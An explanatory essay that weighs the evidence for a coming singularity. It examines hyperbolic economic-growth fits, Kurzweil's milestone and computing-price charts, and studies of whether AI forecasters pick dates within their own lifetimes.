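In this picture, growth stays at one rate for a very long time rather than speeding up steadily. The rate rises when a new way of producing things, which has been growing quickly in a small part of the economy, becomes large enough to determine the overall rate. Hanson suggests that the faster ways may have been impossible until the economy reached a certain size or density. Output grew a few hundredfold under hunting and again under farming, and each change made growth more than a hundred times faster.

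If another change of the same kind occurred, output would double in 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, depending on which past speed-up it resembled. In the abstract of another version, Hanson refers to doubling times of days rather than weeks and says that history only "weakly suggests" such a change within the next century. The evidence is weak because the three figures come from only three past speed-ups. To get the third, he had to count the growth of animal brains over 550 million years as an earlier stage of the same process, though he concedes that brain size doesn't translate very directly into output.

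Growth since 2000 provides a partial check on Hanson's fit. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of about 11 percent a year. Hanson did not expect the world to reach that rate soon, because in his fit industry takes over from farming very gradually. But in 2020, when the two were to be equally large, his equation implies growth of about 5.5 percent, roughly halfway between their rates. According to Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average growth rate of about 3.7 percent a year. The acceleration that Hanson's equation required over those two decades, even without a new way of growing, did not happen.

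### World output with chance built in

Roodman went back to the smooth curve but tried to treat it more rigorously. He was working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. His data on economic output run from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $73.6 trillion in 2019, at 1990 prices. His model adds random shocks at every moment, and each shock affects everything that follows, so an early plague can delay an invention by centuries. When he used the model to simulate history many times, growth exploded before 3000 BC in one run and still had not exploded by AD 5000 in others.

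The fit depends mainly on how strongly the size of the economy affects its growth rate. Roodman estimates this effect at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. A value of zero would mean exponential growth. At 0.55, when the economy doubles in size, its growth rate rises by about 46 percent.

Roodman had hoped that the random shocks would make infinity a possible outcome instead of an inevitable one. They did not. Starting from the 2019 figure, the fitted model gives odds of 1 in 10⁶⁹ that output never explodes, and the median date for the explosion is 2047, give or take 16 years. This is evidence against the suspicion that such dates always come from their authors' hopes. He was trying to soften the result, and the calculation still came out two years from Kurzweil's 2045. (With a range 32 years wide, the agreement isn't much of a confirmation of Kurzweil.)

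The stated range is also too narrow. It accounts for the randomness of history and the imprecision of the fit, but it assumes that the equation has the right form. Roodman tested that assumption by fitting the model to the data up to each date, simulating the next stretch of history many times, and checking where the real figure fell among the simulations. If the model were right, the real figures should have been spread evenly across the simulated range. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above nearly all the simulations, and all four figures since 1990 were low. Growth jumped in the nineteenth century by more than a smooth acceleration can explain, and then did not keep accelerating.

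By a rough calculation, the world is now growing much more slowly than the curve implies. Without the random shocks, an effect of 0.55 means that the annual growth rate should equal about 1.8 divided by the number of years left before infinity. If infinity comes in 2047, growth in 2026 should be nearly 9 percent. World growth is actually around 3 percent, which by the same rule puts infinity 61 years away, in 2087. Each year of steady 3 percent growth delays that date by a year. A forecaster who refits the curve from time to time can therefore keep predicting a singularity a few decades ahead for as long as growth stays steady.

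### Why economists get steady growth

Standard economic theory produces a curve similar to Roodman's, so he doesn't regard its shape as a mere coincidence. In his example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, machinery, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, reinvestment doubles all four. Doubling labour, machinery and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. Reinvestment is now four times as large, so each input rises from 2 to 6, and output rises to 6 times 6, or 36. In the next generation, output reaches 1,764. Technology causes the acceleration because everyone can use an idea at once, unlike a machine.

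Most textbook models rule out this result by assumption. In the 1950s Robert Solow assumed that technology and labour grow at fixed rates that nothing else in his model can affect, which leads to steady growth. Roodman argues that when economists let wealth affect the pace of invention, as it surely does, steady growth almost never results. He adds that output can accelerate even as new ideas become harder to find.

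This is a good reply to the objection that accelerating growth is absurd in principle. But Roodman admits that he then has to explain why growth has been so steady in the United States, where output per person has grown by about 1.7 percent a year since 1820. Population growth cannot easily explain the steadiness, since it fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s. The theory of acceleration fits rough estimates covering ten thousand years better than it fits the much more reliable ones for the last two centuries.

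Accelerating growth can also end in collapse. When Roodman added exhaustible natural resources to his model, output shot up and then collapsed as the resources ran out. He treats a projection of infinite output as a sign that the system is unstable. He considers AI the most likely cause of another upswing, and environmental damage one possible cause of a fall.

### How much of the record is guesswork

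In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel objected that these curves rely on estimates of ancient population that are largely guesses. Such estimates cannot show whether growth sped up smoothly before modern times or stayed slow and uneven. Without them, the main evidence for acceleration comes from the few centuries around the industrial revolution, which a single jump from slow to fast growth explains as well as smooth acceleration does.

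Studies of early population and early economic output do not confirm each other, because to a large extent they are fits to the same guesses. Roodman's output figure for 10,000 BC is a guess of 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, an estimate of bare subsistence. Hanson's early figures also come from population estimates. Both men drew, directly or through others, on the population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who conceded that their treatment of the earlier periods was hypothetical.

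Still, growth has certainly sped up since prehistory, even if the early figures are badly wrong. From 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman's series grows by an average of 0.09 percent a year. If his first figure is ten times too high or too low, the average is still only 0.07 to 0.11 percent, and modern growth is around thirty times that. But the early figures are too uncertain to show whether growth sped up along a curve, which might be expected to continue, or in one or two jumps, which might not recur. The results of Roodman's own test, with surprises in the nineteenth century and a shortfall since 1990, look more like a jump.

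### Looking for acceleration in modern data

The economist William Nordhaus also avoided relying on guesses about ancient times. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he asked what the economy would look like if a singularity were approaching. In his model, whether growth speeds up depends on how easily computers can replace other inputs, above all human labour. If they replace labour only partly, the jobs that still need people limit growth across the whole economy, however cheap computing becomes. If they replace it easily, growth speeds up, and several signs should appear well before a singularity. For example, productivity should grow faster each decade, and a rising share of income should go to the owners of machines instead of to workers.

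He looked for these signs mainly in American statistics and found most of them missing. A few trends, including the share of income going to capital, were moving in the predicted direction, but so slowly that the acceleration would still be many decades off. His method is more useful than a fitted curve because it gives signs that anyone can check again later. His data end before the present generation of AI, though, so his answer applies only to the earlier period.

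In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon measured total factor productivity in the United States, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it and a rough gauge of technical progress. It rose by about 1.9 percent a year between 1920 and 1970 and only about a third as fast afterwards, apart from a brief revival around 2000. Gordon argues that growth slowed because electricity, running water and the car transformed daily life in a way that can happen only once, and computers have changed fewer parts of it.

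Progress may even be slower than exponential. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) compared the usual account of total factor productivity, in which it rises by a constant percentage, with one in which it rises by a constant amount, so that the percentage shrinks as the total grows. Productivity that rises by one point a year grows by 2 percent when it stands at 50 and by 1 percent when it stands at 100. Across countries and periods, they found strong evidence for constant amounts, even when they started by treating that as unlikely. Long-term forecasts that assumed constant amounts were also more useful.

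This finding and Roodman's curve lead to opposite forecasts, though they do not strictly contradict each other, since the finding concerns productivity in modern economies and the curve concerns total output since the Stone Age. For the next few decades, the modern evidence deserves more weight because its figures are far better and it describes economies in which parents no longer respond to wealth by having more children. A forecaster who prefers the long curve needs a reason to think that the old link between wealth and population growth will return.

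### The feedback that AI might restore

The usual reason is AI. Alexander (2019), in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, builds the argument around von Foerster's equation. For most of history, more people meant more inventors, whose inventions made it possible to feed more people, and each round of this loop was a little faster than the last. Population growth began to slow in the 1960s. Technology kept making people richer, but the added wealth no longer produced a proportional increase in inventors. Alexander thinks AI could restore the loop, because a company that wanted more researchers could buy computers instead of waiting twenty years for children to grow up.

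The argument fits the history well: one mechanism explains both the long acceleration and the recent steady growth, and why that steadiness need not last. But such explanations are easy to construct after a forecast has failed, and the same loop would also have explained continued acceleration.

The repair works only if AI replaces researchers almost completely. If people still have to run the experiments or decide what is worth building, they become the scarce input, and their pace limits how fast output grows. This is Nordhaus's condition applied to research. Even with full replacement, each new idea may take more work to find than the last, so whether the loop accelerates depends on the returns to research.

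An Open Philanthropy report on whether AI could cause explosive growth defines transformative AI as AI that raises the growth of world output to 20 or 30 percent a year. That is roughly ten times the present rate, and output would double every three or four years. Ajeya Cotra, the Open Philanthropy researcher who wrote the definition, estimated about an 80 percent chance of transformative AI by 2100.

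For the feedback loop to return, AI must make the economy better at producing things, including more AI. A boom in building data centres would not be enough to show this, because construction adds to spending only once. World output is still growing at around 3 percent a year, so it shows no sign of such a change yet.

This is stronger evidence against a smooth acceleration than against a sudden one. A smooth hyperbola should already have pushed growth well above 3 percent, and it hasn't. Hanson's sudden changes are harder to rule out because he expects a new way of growing to spread for some time in a small part of the economy before it affects the total. The start of such a change would look like a fast-growing AI industry. But by his account, most industries that outgrow the economy slow down once the economy's size begins to limit them, and an industry very rarely pulls the whole economy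 up to its own growth rate.

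## Kurzweil's charts of milestones and computing power

Kurzweil bases his forecast more on technology itself than on economic output, using mainly two kinds of chart. One shows important events in the history of life arriving faster and faster. The other tracks how much computing a given sum of money buys. Anyone with a price list can check a computing chart, but a milestone chart depends on somebody's opinion about which events matter. Critics often dismiss the two together despite this difference.

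### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, sets out the theory behind both kinds of chart. He argues that progress in evolution and technology speeds up because the products of each stage are used to create the next. Engineers, for example, use existing computers to design new ones. He adds that success attracts money, which speeds up progress further, and that when a method eventually reaches its limits, inventors switch to another.

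He turned this into a small model. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Suppose that the computing power a dollar buys is proportional to W, and that W grows in proportion to all the computing power in use. With constant spending, dW/dt = kW, which is ordinary exponential growth. If spending also grows exponentially, at a rate a, the equation becomes

dW/dt = ke^(at)W, which gives W = W₀e^((k/a)(e^(at) − 1))

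Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth. The doubling time keeps shrinking, as in hyperbolic growth, but too slowly for the quantity to become infinite in a finite time. In the long run, successive doublings take times proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and that series has no finite sum.

Kurzweil applies the law well beyond computers. In 2001 he thought the overall rate of progress was doubling every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. But overall progress has no unit, so he has to count milestones to show that it accelerates.

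### How the milestone chart works

Each point on the milestone chart represents an event, from the origin of life to the computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago the event happened, and the vertical axis shows how much time passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the time by ten. The points fall close to a straight line that runs from very long gaps in the distant past to gaps of a few decades in the twentieth century.

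An invented history of a village shows how easily such a line appears.

| Event | Years ago | Years until next event | Gap as share of years ago |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First farm | 8,000 | 5,500 | 69% |
| Burial mound | 2,500 | 1,900 | 76% |
| Church | 600 | 400 | 67% |
| Bridge | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| School | 40 | 25 | 63% |
| Supermarket | 15 | 12 | 80% |
| Roundabout | 3 | | |

On logarithmic axes, the six events that have a successor lie almost exactly on a straight line. R², the usual measure of how closely points follow a line, is 0.998 out of a possible 1. Nobody would conclude from this that the village is approaching a singularity. The close fit comes from the choice of events, since the list leaves out most of what happened in the Bronze Age but includes the roundabout.

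*Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), a blog post, gives the algebra. Suppose that someone spreads events evenly along a logarithmic timeline, so that each event is a fixed fraction c of the age of the one before. After an event t years ago, the gap is (1 − c)t, and

log(gap) = log(t) + log(1 − c)

which is a straight line. The spacing can be quite uneven, because a deviation of a factor of two hardly shows on axes that cover many powers of ten.

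A list of milestones can produce a flat line instead, if the gaps between them are all equal. But 28 milestones spread evenly over the age of the universe would be about half a billion years apart, so human history would include one at most. Choosing a short list that includes both the first stars and the printing press therefore builds in the acceleration.

### Who chose the events

The biologist PZ Myers objects that Kurzweil's biological milestones, such as the first mammals and the first primates, are just the branchings that led to humans. The ancestry of cows has similar branchings, and cows and humans share their ancestors for most of the history of life. Kurzweil had already given a partial answer in his book, where he plotted fifteen lists from different sources and showed that the milestones in each come faster over time.

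Modis, who had collected nearly all of those lists, rejects the defence. By his count, only twelve of the fifteen were independent. He had guessed one himself and supplied the dates for another. The third was his own average of thirteen others, which, he complains, Kurzweil counted as a further source. One of the remaining twelve was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class.

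Even a dozen independent lists could share a bias, since their compilers all lived at about the same time. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber listed milestones separated by gaps that halve each time as they approach 2040. Measured in 80-year lifetimes before that date, modern humans spread out from Africa 512 lifetimes earlier, agriculture began 128 lifetimes earlier, writing began 64 lifetimes earlier, and the World Wide Web spread half a lifetime earlier. All the dates fit to within about 10 percent. He then suggested that the pattern may only reflect how people remember history, because memory and history books may give equal space to stretches of time that double in length the further back they go. A historian in 1525 could have noted Western printing in about 1444, the European discovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation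 another 24 years later, and concluded that history would converge around 1540.

Modis's list somewhat supports this suspicion. It counts the printing press, the discovery of America and the scientific method as one milestone, although a historian in 1525 might well have counted the first two separately. His method makes such lumping more likely, because the time intervals he uses to group events are longer for the more distant past.

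Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, concedes that the memory objection has some truth. He replies that the most important events should be remembered anyway, and that his curve depends mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, which are too recent for anyone to have forgotten. His reply does not address the lumping of separate events into one milestone. For example, his milestone for the years around 1900 combines nineteen entries from his sources, including electricity, the car, the aeroplane and the First World War.

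Schmidhuber also gave a reason to distrust his own list. He was born in 1963, was very interested in seeing history converge, and could not expect to live long past 2040. This, he wrote, "may motivate him to uncover certain historic patterns that fit his desires". Such a list can reflect its author's wishes even if every date is correct, because there are thousands of events to choose from.

### A chart that always points to the present

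Kurzweil's milestone chart stopped about thirty years before he published it. The journalist Kevin Drum (2005), in a Washington Monthly post called *The Singularity*, extended the line to that summer and found that major inventions should be arriving about once a week. Kurzweil replied by email that nobody can validly extend such a plot, because its time axis counts back from the present and has no room for the future. He meant it only to show that progress had accelerated in the past. (The village suggests that it cannot establish even that.)

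Kelly went further in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, arguing that the chart would have pointed to "now" whenever someone drew it, including in 1800.

For six of Modis's milestones, from the invention of agriculture to the Renaissance, the gap before the next milestone is between 41 and 63 percent of the event's age, counting back from 2000. Counting back from 1800, it is between 43 and 93 percent. Both sets look roughly straight on logarithmic axes, so someone making the chart in 1800 could have used the same events to announce a singularity that year.

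If each gap between milestones is a fixed share of the time left before the present, the milestones follow the hyperbolic pattern, which reaches infinity at the present. Von Foerster's group estimated its date of infinity from population figures, whereas the date on the milestone chart is just the year from which somebody counted back. The chart therefore cannot support 2045 or any other date.

Not all researchers who find a real regularity in the sequence of milestones expect an explosion. Andrey Korotayev thinks that simple formulas describe the growth of complexity on Earth over billions of years surprisingly well, but he interprets the singularity point as the start of a long slowdown in the pace of change.

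### Modis's missing milestones

To make a forecast from the milestones, Modis needed to measure how much change each one brought. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and he assumed that all the milestones on his list were equally important. The change is then inversely proportional to the time until the next milestone, so if the next one comes in half the time, the present one brought twice as much change.

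This gave him 27 values, since nobody can calculate a value for the 28th milestone until the 29th arrives. He fitted two curves to them, an exponential and the bell-shaped curve that describes the growth rate of an S-curve. He then used each curve to calculate dates.

| Milestone | Exponential | S-curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
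| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

By 2022, the exponential would have required a new milestone every six days, with infinite change less than a year later.

The two curves fitted the past data about equally well except at the last point, which the exponential overshot, so the data did not show which curve was right. Modis has long warned against using R², which Kurzweil prints beside his exponential fits, to choose between curves. A steep straight line and a nearly flat one are perfectly correlated, Modis points out, yet one would be a terrible description of the other. For American economic output, the exponential's R² is close to 1, but Modis found that an S-curve fitted much better, with a chi-square (a measure of total error) of 1,112 against the exponential's 3,250. Modis still reports R² for his own milestone curve, now 0.98, together with checks that rule out a mismatch like the one between the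 two lines, but not the possibility that some other curve fits equally well.

In an update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis counted three milestones that the exponential trend had predicted but that had not occurred. By 2021 he counted five. He also suggested that the milestone expected around 2033 might be a cluster of advances that included AI.

In 2025 he revised his assessment, and he now counts AI as a milestone that arrived in 2023, comparable to the internet or the printing press. That is fourteen years after the first date the exponential predicted and ten years before the S-curve's date, so neither curve predicted it well. The exponential also predicted four more milestones that have not appeared. After refitting the curve, he expects the next milestone around 2050 to 2052.

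Whether the AI advances of 2025 and 2026 count as another milestone depends on how finely one divides recent history. Modis would presumably merge them with the 2023 milestone, as he merges other neighbouring events. If he counted a separate milestone in 2026, the gap after 2023 would be three years instead of 27 to 29. By his formula, AI would then have brought nine or ten times as much change as his curve predicts, and the milestones would no longer fit a bell shape.

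Modis currently chooses the milestones, with some help. For the 2025 list he wrote to more than a hundred Nobel laureates, but only two of the laureates he lists as contributors suggested additions. He reused an older list from a third laureate, the biochemist Paul Boyer, and added 25 milestones from ChatGPT after checking and editing them. Boyer had also named two future milestones, in which humans devastate the environment and then disappear. In 2012, Modis cited a friend's proposal to add Facebook to the milestones as an example of how people overrate recent events, but social media now appears in the label of his AI milestone.

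*The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) describes the method as a heuristic, not a precise measure, and the same caution applies to the test Modis built on it. The missing milestones count against forecasts that extended the exponential, but they are much weaker evidence that change has peaked. Those forecasts implied a milestone as important as the printing press every few days, and no reasonable list contains that many.

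### What a thousand dollars buys

Computing charts avoid most of these problems because their quantities have units. Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. He chose the machines, but anyone can look up another and check whether it fits the trend. Speed per $1,000 doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

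Other researchers found a similar acceleration in the world's total computing capacity. According to *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay on Kurzweil's forecast, capacity grew 42-fold from 1986 to 1993, 81-fold over the next seven years and 130-fold over the seven after that, so the doubling time fell from about sixteen months to twelve. These figures are much better evidence of acceleration than any list of milestones, although they reflect increased spending as well as better machines.

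Moore's law in the narrow sense concerns the number of transistors on a chip, and it has lasted longer than Kurzweil expected in 2001, when he predicted it would end by 2019. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and doubling every two years from there gives about 440 billion in 2026. Nvidia's Rubin, an AI chip announced for 2026, has 336 billion, which puts it nine months behind that pace. But Nvidia makes it by joining two large pieces of silicon, and each piece on its own is nearly three years behind.

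Computation per dollar matters more to Kurzweil's argument, and there he was too optimistic. He fitted this formula to the twentieth-century machines:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

It gives 2.5 × 10⁹ for 2000, about 10¹⁶ for 2023 and about 10¹⁷ for 2026. But *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that the best 2023 machine in Kurzweil's own later data fell two orders of magnitude short of that year's figure, which puts it at around 10¹⁴. The H100, at $30,000, comes out somewhat lower.

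Growth from 2.5 × 10⁹ to 10¹⁴ in 23 years is a doubling every eighteen months. Computing kept getting exponentially cheaper, but the decline in price stopped accelerating. The law of accelerating returns requires the doubling time to keep shrinking, but it grew from one year to one and a half. Even if it had returned to one year after 2023, $1,000 would buy about 8 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in 2026, less than a hundredth of what the formula gives.

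This affects the 2045 date because Kurzweil derived it from the price of computing. In 2005 he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations a second by the mid-2040s, when the computers built each year would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains together. At one doubling every eighteen months, $1,000 would not buy 10²⁶ calculations a second until about 2083. *Halfway to the Singularity* is more pessimistic, giving 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ as much more likely by 2045 and 10¹⁹ as the most one could hope for.

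The essay also notes that Kurzweil never explained why he set the threshold at a billion times human capacity. At one doubling a year, a threshold of a million would have put the singularity about ten years earlier, and a trillion about ten years later. The trend gives no basis for choosing among these numbers. In his 2024 book he repeated the date and updated his price data to 2023 but, according to the essay, made no new numerical forecasts. He kept 2045 after the calculation behind it proved wrong by a factor of a hundred, which suggests that the date no longer depends on the data he derived it from. He may have other grounds for it, such as his expectation that people will connect their brains to AI, but the price chart is not evidence for those.

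### From computing power to intelligence

None of these charts measures intelligence. To relate them to intelligence, Kurzweil estimated in 2001 that the brain does 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, assuming 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023. It actually bought roughly 10¹⁴, the low end of the range he gave for the brain in 2005. His estimates for the brain differ by a factor of a hundred, which is as large as the error in his price forecast.

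In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and said that the software was even more important. He thought the most compelling way to get the software was to copy the brain, first by scanning frozen slices and, by about 2030, by sending tiny robots through it. He also mentioned training artificial neural networks to read, and thought that computers would read and understand books on their own by the 2010s. AI developers took this second route, training networks on huge quantities of text without a detailed scan of anybody's brain.

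Cheap computing made that possible, but so did companies' willingness to buy far more than $1,000 worth of it. A large enough budget can make up for a slow fall in prices, and a better training method can reduce the amount of computing needed. Kurzweil's price chart includes neither budgets nor training methods. In 2023, $1,000 bought about as much computing as his formula had predicted for 2017, so a forecaster who relied on the chart would have expected AI to be running six years late. Modis chose 2023 as the year AI arrived as a milestone, ten years ahead of his own forecast.

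## Whether predicted dates follow the predictor's lifespan

The price of computing no longer supports Kurzweil's date of 2045, so a reader might suspect that he chose it because he hopes to live to see it. He was born in 1948 and would turn 97 that year, an age he may well hope to reach because he expects rapid progress in medicine. One case proves little, because somebody could hope to live to see almost any date in the next few decades. Researchers have therefore compared many people's predictions with their ages to find out whether forecasters in general pick dates within their own lifetimes.

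### Maes's talk and Kelly's chart

Maes gave her talk "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea" in 1993 at Ars Electronica, an art and technology festival in Linz, Austria. The fullest account is in *Flesh and Machines*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who attended the festival and had earlier supervised her as a postdoctoral researcher. Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013) reprints the passage. Brooks recalls that Maes found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted that minds would be copied into computers, that she plotted the year each had named and the year he would turn seventy, and that the two matched every time.

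Nobody can check this because, according to Kelly's post on The Technium, Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data. Ars Electronica's *Festival-Program 1993* (1993) lists a contribution from her, but under the title "Building Artificial Creatures". We don't know how many people she plotted or how closely the years agreed. A few colleagues of about the same age who all named about the same decade would have been enough to make a striking chart.

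Kelly tried to replace the lost data in 2007. He and a researcher gathered every prediction of the singularity they could find, along with the predictors' birth dates. In half the cases, the predictor would live to see the singularity if he reached 100. Kelly thought this supported Maes, but half is less than the "most" in Kelly's own law. A lifespan of 100 is also generous. Kurzweil, for example, will see his predicted singularity if he lives to 100, but not if he dies at 80.

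Under Kelly's loose wording of the law, any date within the predictor's remaining life counts, so a thirty-year-old could satisfy it with almost any date in the next fifty years, whatever his reasons for choosing it. Maes had noticed a stricter pattern, in which the dates fell close to the end of each predictor's life. That would be much harder to explain without wishful thinking, because nothing about the technology would lead a young forecaster to expect the singularity decades later than an old one would.

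### Twelve predictions out of fifty-five

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) reported the first test with surviving data. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had collected 257 predictions about AI from literature published since 1950. Many were undated arguments, such as claims that computers can never think, but 95 gave a date for the arrival of human-level AI.

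Few of those 95 named a single year, so Armstrong assigned one to each. He used the midpoint of a range, the year someone gave a 50 percent chance, or the median expert's answer in a survey. He didn't adjust the dates of people who had predicted a machine somewhat below or above human level, because the two groups were about the same size.

For 55 of the predictions, Armstrong and Sotala could estimate when the predictor would die. They subtracted the expected year of death from the predicted year of AI, so a result of zero would fit the strict law perfectly. Only 12 of the 55 results (22 percent) were within five years of zero, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the evidence did not support the law.

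The paper does not calculate how many predictions would fall in that range by chance, so we can't tell from it whether 22 percent is low. A rough answer is possible from an earlier version of the analysis, Armstrong's *AI timeline predictions* (2012), because Sotala posted the individual results in the discussion below it. He kept one prediction from each of 37 people and assumed that they would die at 80, or immediately if they were already older. The predicted dates ranged from 41 years before the predictor's assumed death to 184 years after it.

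Six of the 37 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. Seven fell in the eleven years before that period and four in the eleven years after it, so the predictions do not cluster at the end of life. Maes had used the age of seventy, however, and the predictions are slightly more common around that age. Eight people named a year when they would be between 65 and 75, compared with four in the eleven years before and five in the eleven years after. With so few people, that difference could easily be due to chance.

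The data didn't support the loose version any better. Of the 65 predictions that Sotala could compare with an assumed lifespan of 80 years, 31 fell within the predictor's lifetime. When he used only each person's earliest prediction, 19 of 46 did. A reader asked what share would result from pairing ages and predictions at random, and was told in the discussion that it looked roughly the same.

### Always twenty years away

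Armstrong and Sotala also tested the competing folk claim that human-level AI is always predicted to be about twenty years away, and found some support for it. Of 95 predictions, 34 (36 percent) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, a span of only ten years. These were 21 of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts and 13 of the 33 they attributed to non-experts. Fifteen predictions had already failed by 2012, and their predicted waits were similar to those in the rest.

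Forecasters could settle on a standard delay without wanting AI at all. Armstrong and Sotala mention career safety as an explanation. A researcher who says "twenty years" gets credit for working on something that will matter, and he will probably have retired before anyone can show that he was wrong. The delay may also be a habit, since "twenty years" is a convenient way of saying "not soon, but not never". Either explanation would make the forecast a poor guide to the technology, as hope would.

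The explanations lead to different predictions. Suppose Anna is 30 and Ben is 60 in the year 2000, both expect to live to 80, and the evidence always points to a singularity in 2045.

| What determines the date | Anna in 2000 | Ben in 2000 | Anna in 2010 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own lifespan | 2050 | 2020 | 2050 |
| A standard delay of 20 years | 2020 | 2020 | 2030 |
| The evidence | 2045 | 2045 | 2045 |

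Ben's answer doesn't help distinguish the effect of lifespan from habit, because a sixty-year-old who says "twenty years" will always seem to be predicting rescue just before he dies. This may explain why Armstrong saw a very weak tendency for people of about fifty to place AI just within their lifetimes. A group of forecasters in late middle age could also produce Maes's pattern without thinking about immortality. Anna's answer is more informative. Sotala found that younger people were more likely to expect AI in their lifetimes, which is what would happen if people of all ages predicted similar waits, since the young have more years left.

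Asking the same person twice also helps distinguish a lifespan rule from a rolling delay. Kurzweil kept the same dates from 2005 to 2024, so he at least isn't using a rolling delay. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) resurveyed 49 researchers about three years after they had answered a 2016 survey. The group's date for a 50% chance of AI outperforming people at every task had moved from 2062 to 2076. A rolling delay would have moved it by about three years, and a lifespan rule would not have moved it at all. However, the shift was not statistically significant, so it can't decide between the two.

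The evidence for a standard delay between a prediction and its predicted date is weaker than it looks, because predictions made around the same time that name the same date also have similar delays. The median prediction in the database was 2030, and anyone who named 2030 between 2005 and 2012 was predicting a wait of 18 to 25 years. Testing whether the predicted date gets later as time passes requires older predictions, and there are few of them.

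The 15 failures are also a biased sample, because a prediction made in 1970 could have failed by 2012 only if its wait was shorter than 42 years. Armstrong defended the sample on the grounds that the database contained no predictions from before the 1990s with waits of more than fifty years. But when the AI researcher Donald Michie polled colleagues in the early 1970s, 26 of the 63 whose answers appear in *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* expected adult-level AI to take more than fifty years. These answers are not in the database because it recorded only the median of each survey.

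### Errors in the database

In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) showed that the comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. The public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each prediction was reached, in which "expert authority" meant an expert's unexplained judgement. An expert who gave reasons therefore counted as a non-expert. Brooks, Kurzweil, Schmidhuber, Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups.

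Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title. He maintained that experts were still poor at predicting AI, since they disagreed widely and many of their past predictions had failed. Neither the lifespan test nor the combined figure of 34 out of 95 depends on the faulty column.

Armstrong then supplied a new breakdown, which Grace published. It separates researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, from other AI researchers.

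| Group | Predicted a wait of 10 to 25 years | Predicted more than 75 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ a good deal, although some contain only a few people. The preference for about twenty years is also weaker than in the original analysis, where 36 percent of predictions fell between 16 and 25 years. Here the same share falls between 10 and 25 years.

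Grace's project had meanwhile cleaned the data, as AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* explains. The editors removed survey summaries, duplicates and predictions that weren't about general AI. When someone had made several predictions within ten years, the editors kept only one. They also added some that the original had missed, which left 65 predictions instead of 95. The median of the years Armstrong had assigned stayed at 2030, while the mean rose from 2040 to 2046.

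AI Impacts also interpreted the statements differently from Armstrong. Someone who says that AI will come "within about 100 years" may mean much the same as someone who says "in about 100 years", but Armstrong's midpoint rule could date their predictions fifty years apart. AI Impacts recorded the year by which each person implied that AI was more likely than not, and the year until which they implied it was unlikely. The medians were 2037 and 2033 respectively. Both methods involve guesswork, so it is reassuring that they lead to the same conclusion about lifespans.

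That conclusion rests on a correlation of −0.017 between predictors' ages and their expected waits, which means age accounts for about 0.03 percent of the variation in waits. The estimate is imprecise, though. With 65 predictions, the margin of error is about 0.25 either way, and a few very long waits can strongly affect a correlation of this kind.

The result rules out a strong link between age and predicted date across the whole group, but not among a few of its members. If one predictor in five chose a date that exactly matched his lifespan and the other four ignored theirs, the overall correlation would still be weak, and a sample of 65 would probably not reveal it.

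AI Impacts gives a reason to expect such a divided group: people who want to escape death can be expected to skew their predictions mainly for technologies that might save them, such as mind copying, and not for human-level AI. Maes's colleagues may have had a motive to skew their predictions of superhuman AI too, because according to Kelly they believed that the first one would work out how to copy minds almost at once. Most people in the database may not have planned to escape death this way, and nobody has separately tested the predictions of those who did.

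### Who makes predictions in public

All these tests use published predictions, and people who expect AI soon have more reason to publish than people who don't. Predicting an event ten years away seems more urgent than predicting one a century away, and it sells more books. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* illustrates a subtler effect. Suppose ten people write books about life in 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and a researcher will record their predictions. The others will describe a world without AI, so the researcher may never learn when they expect it.

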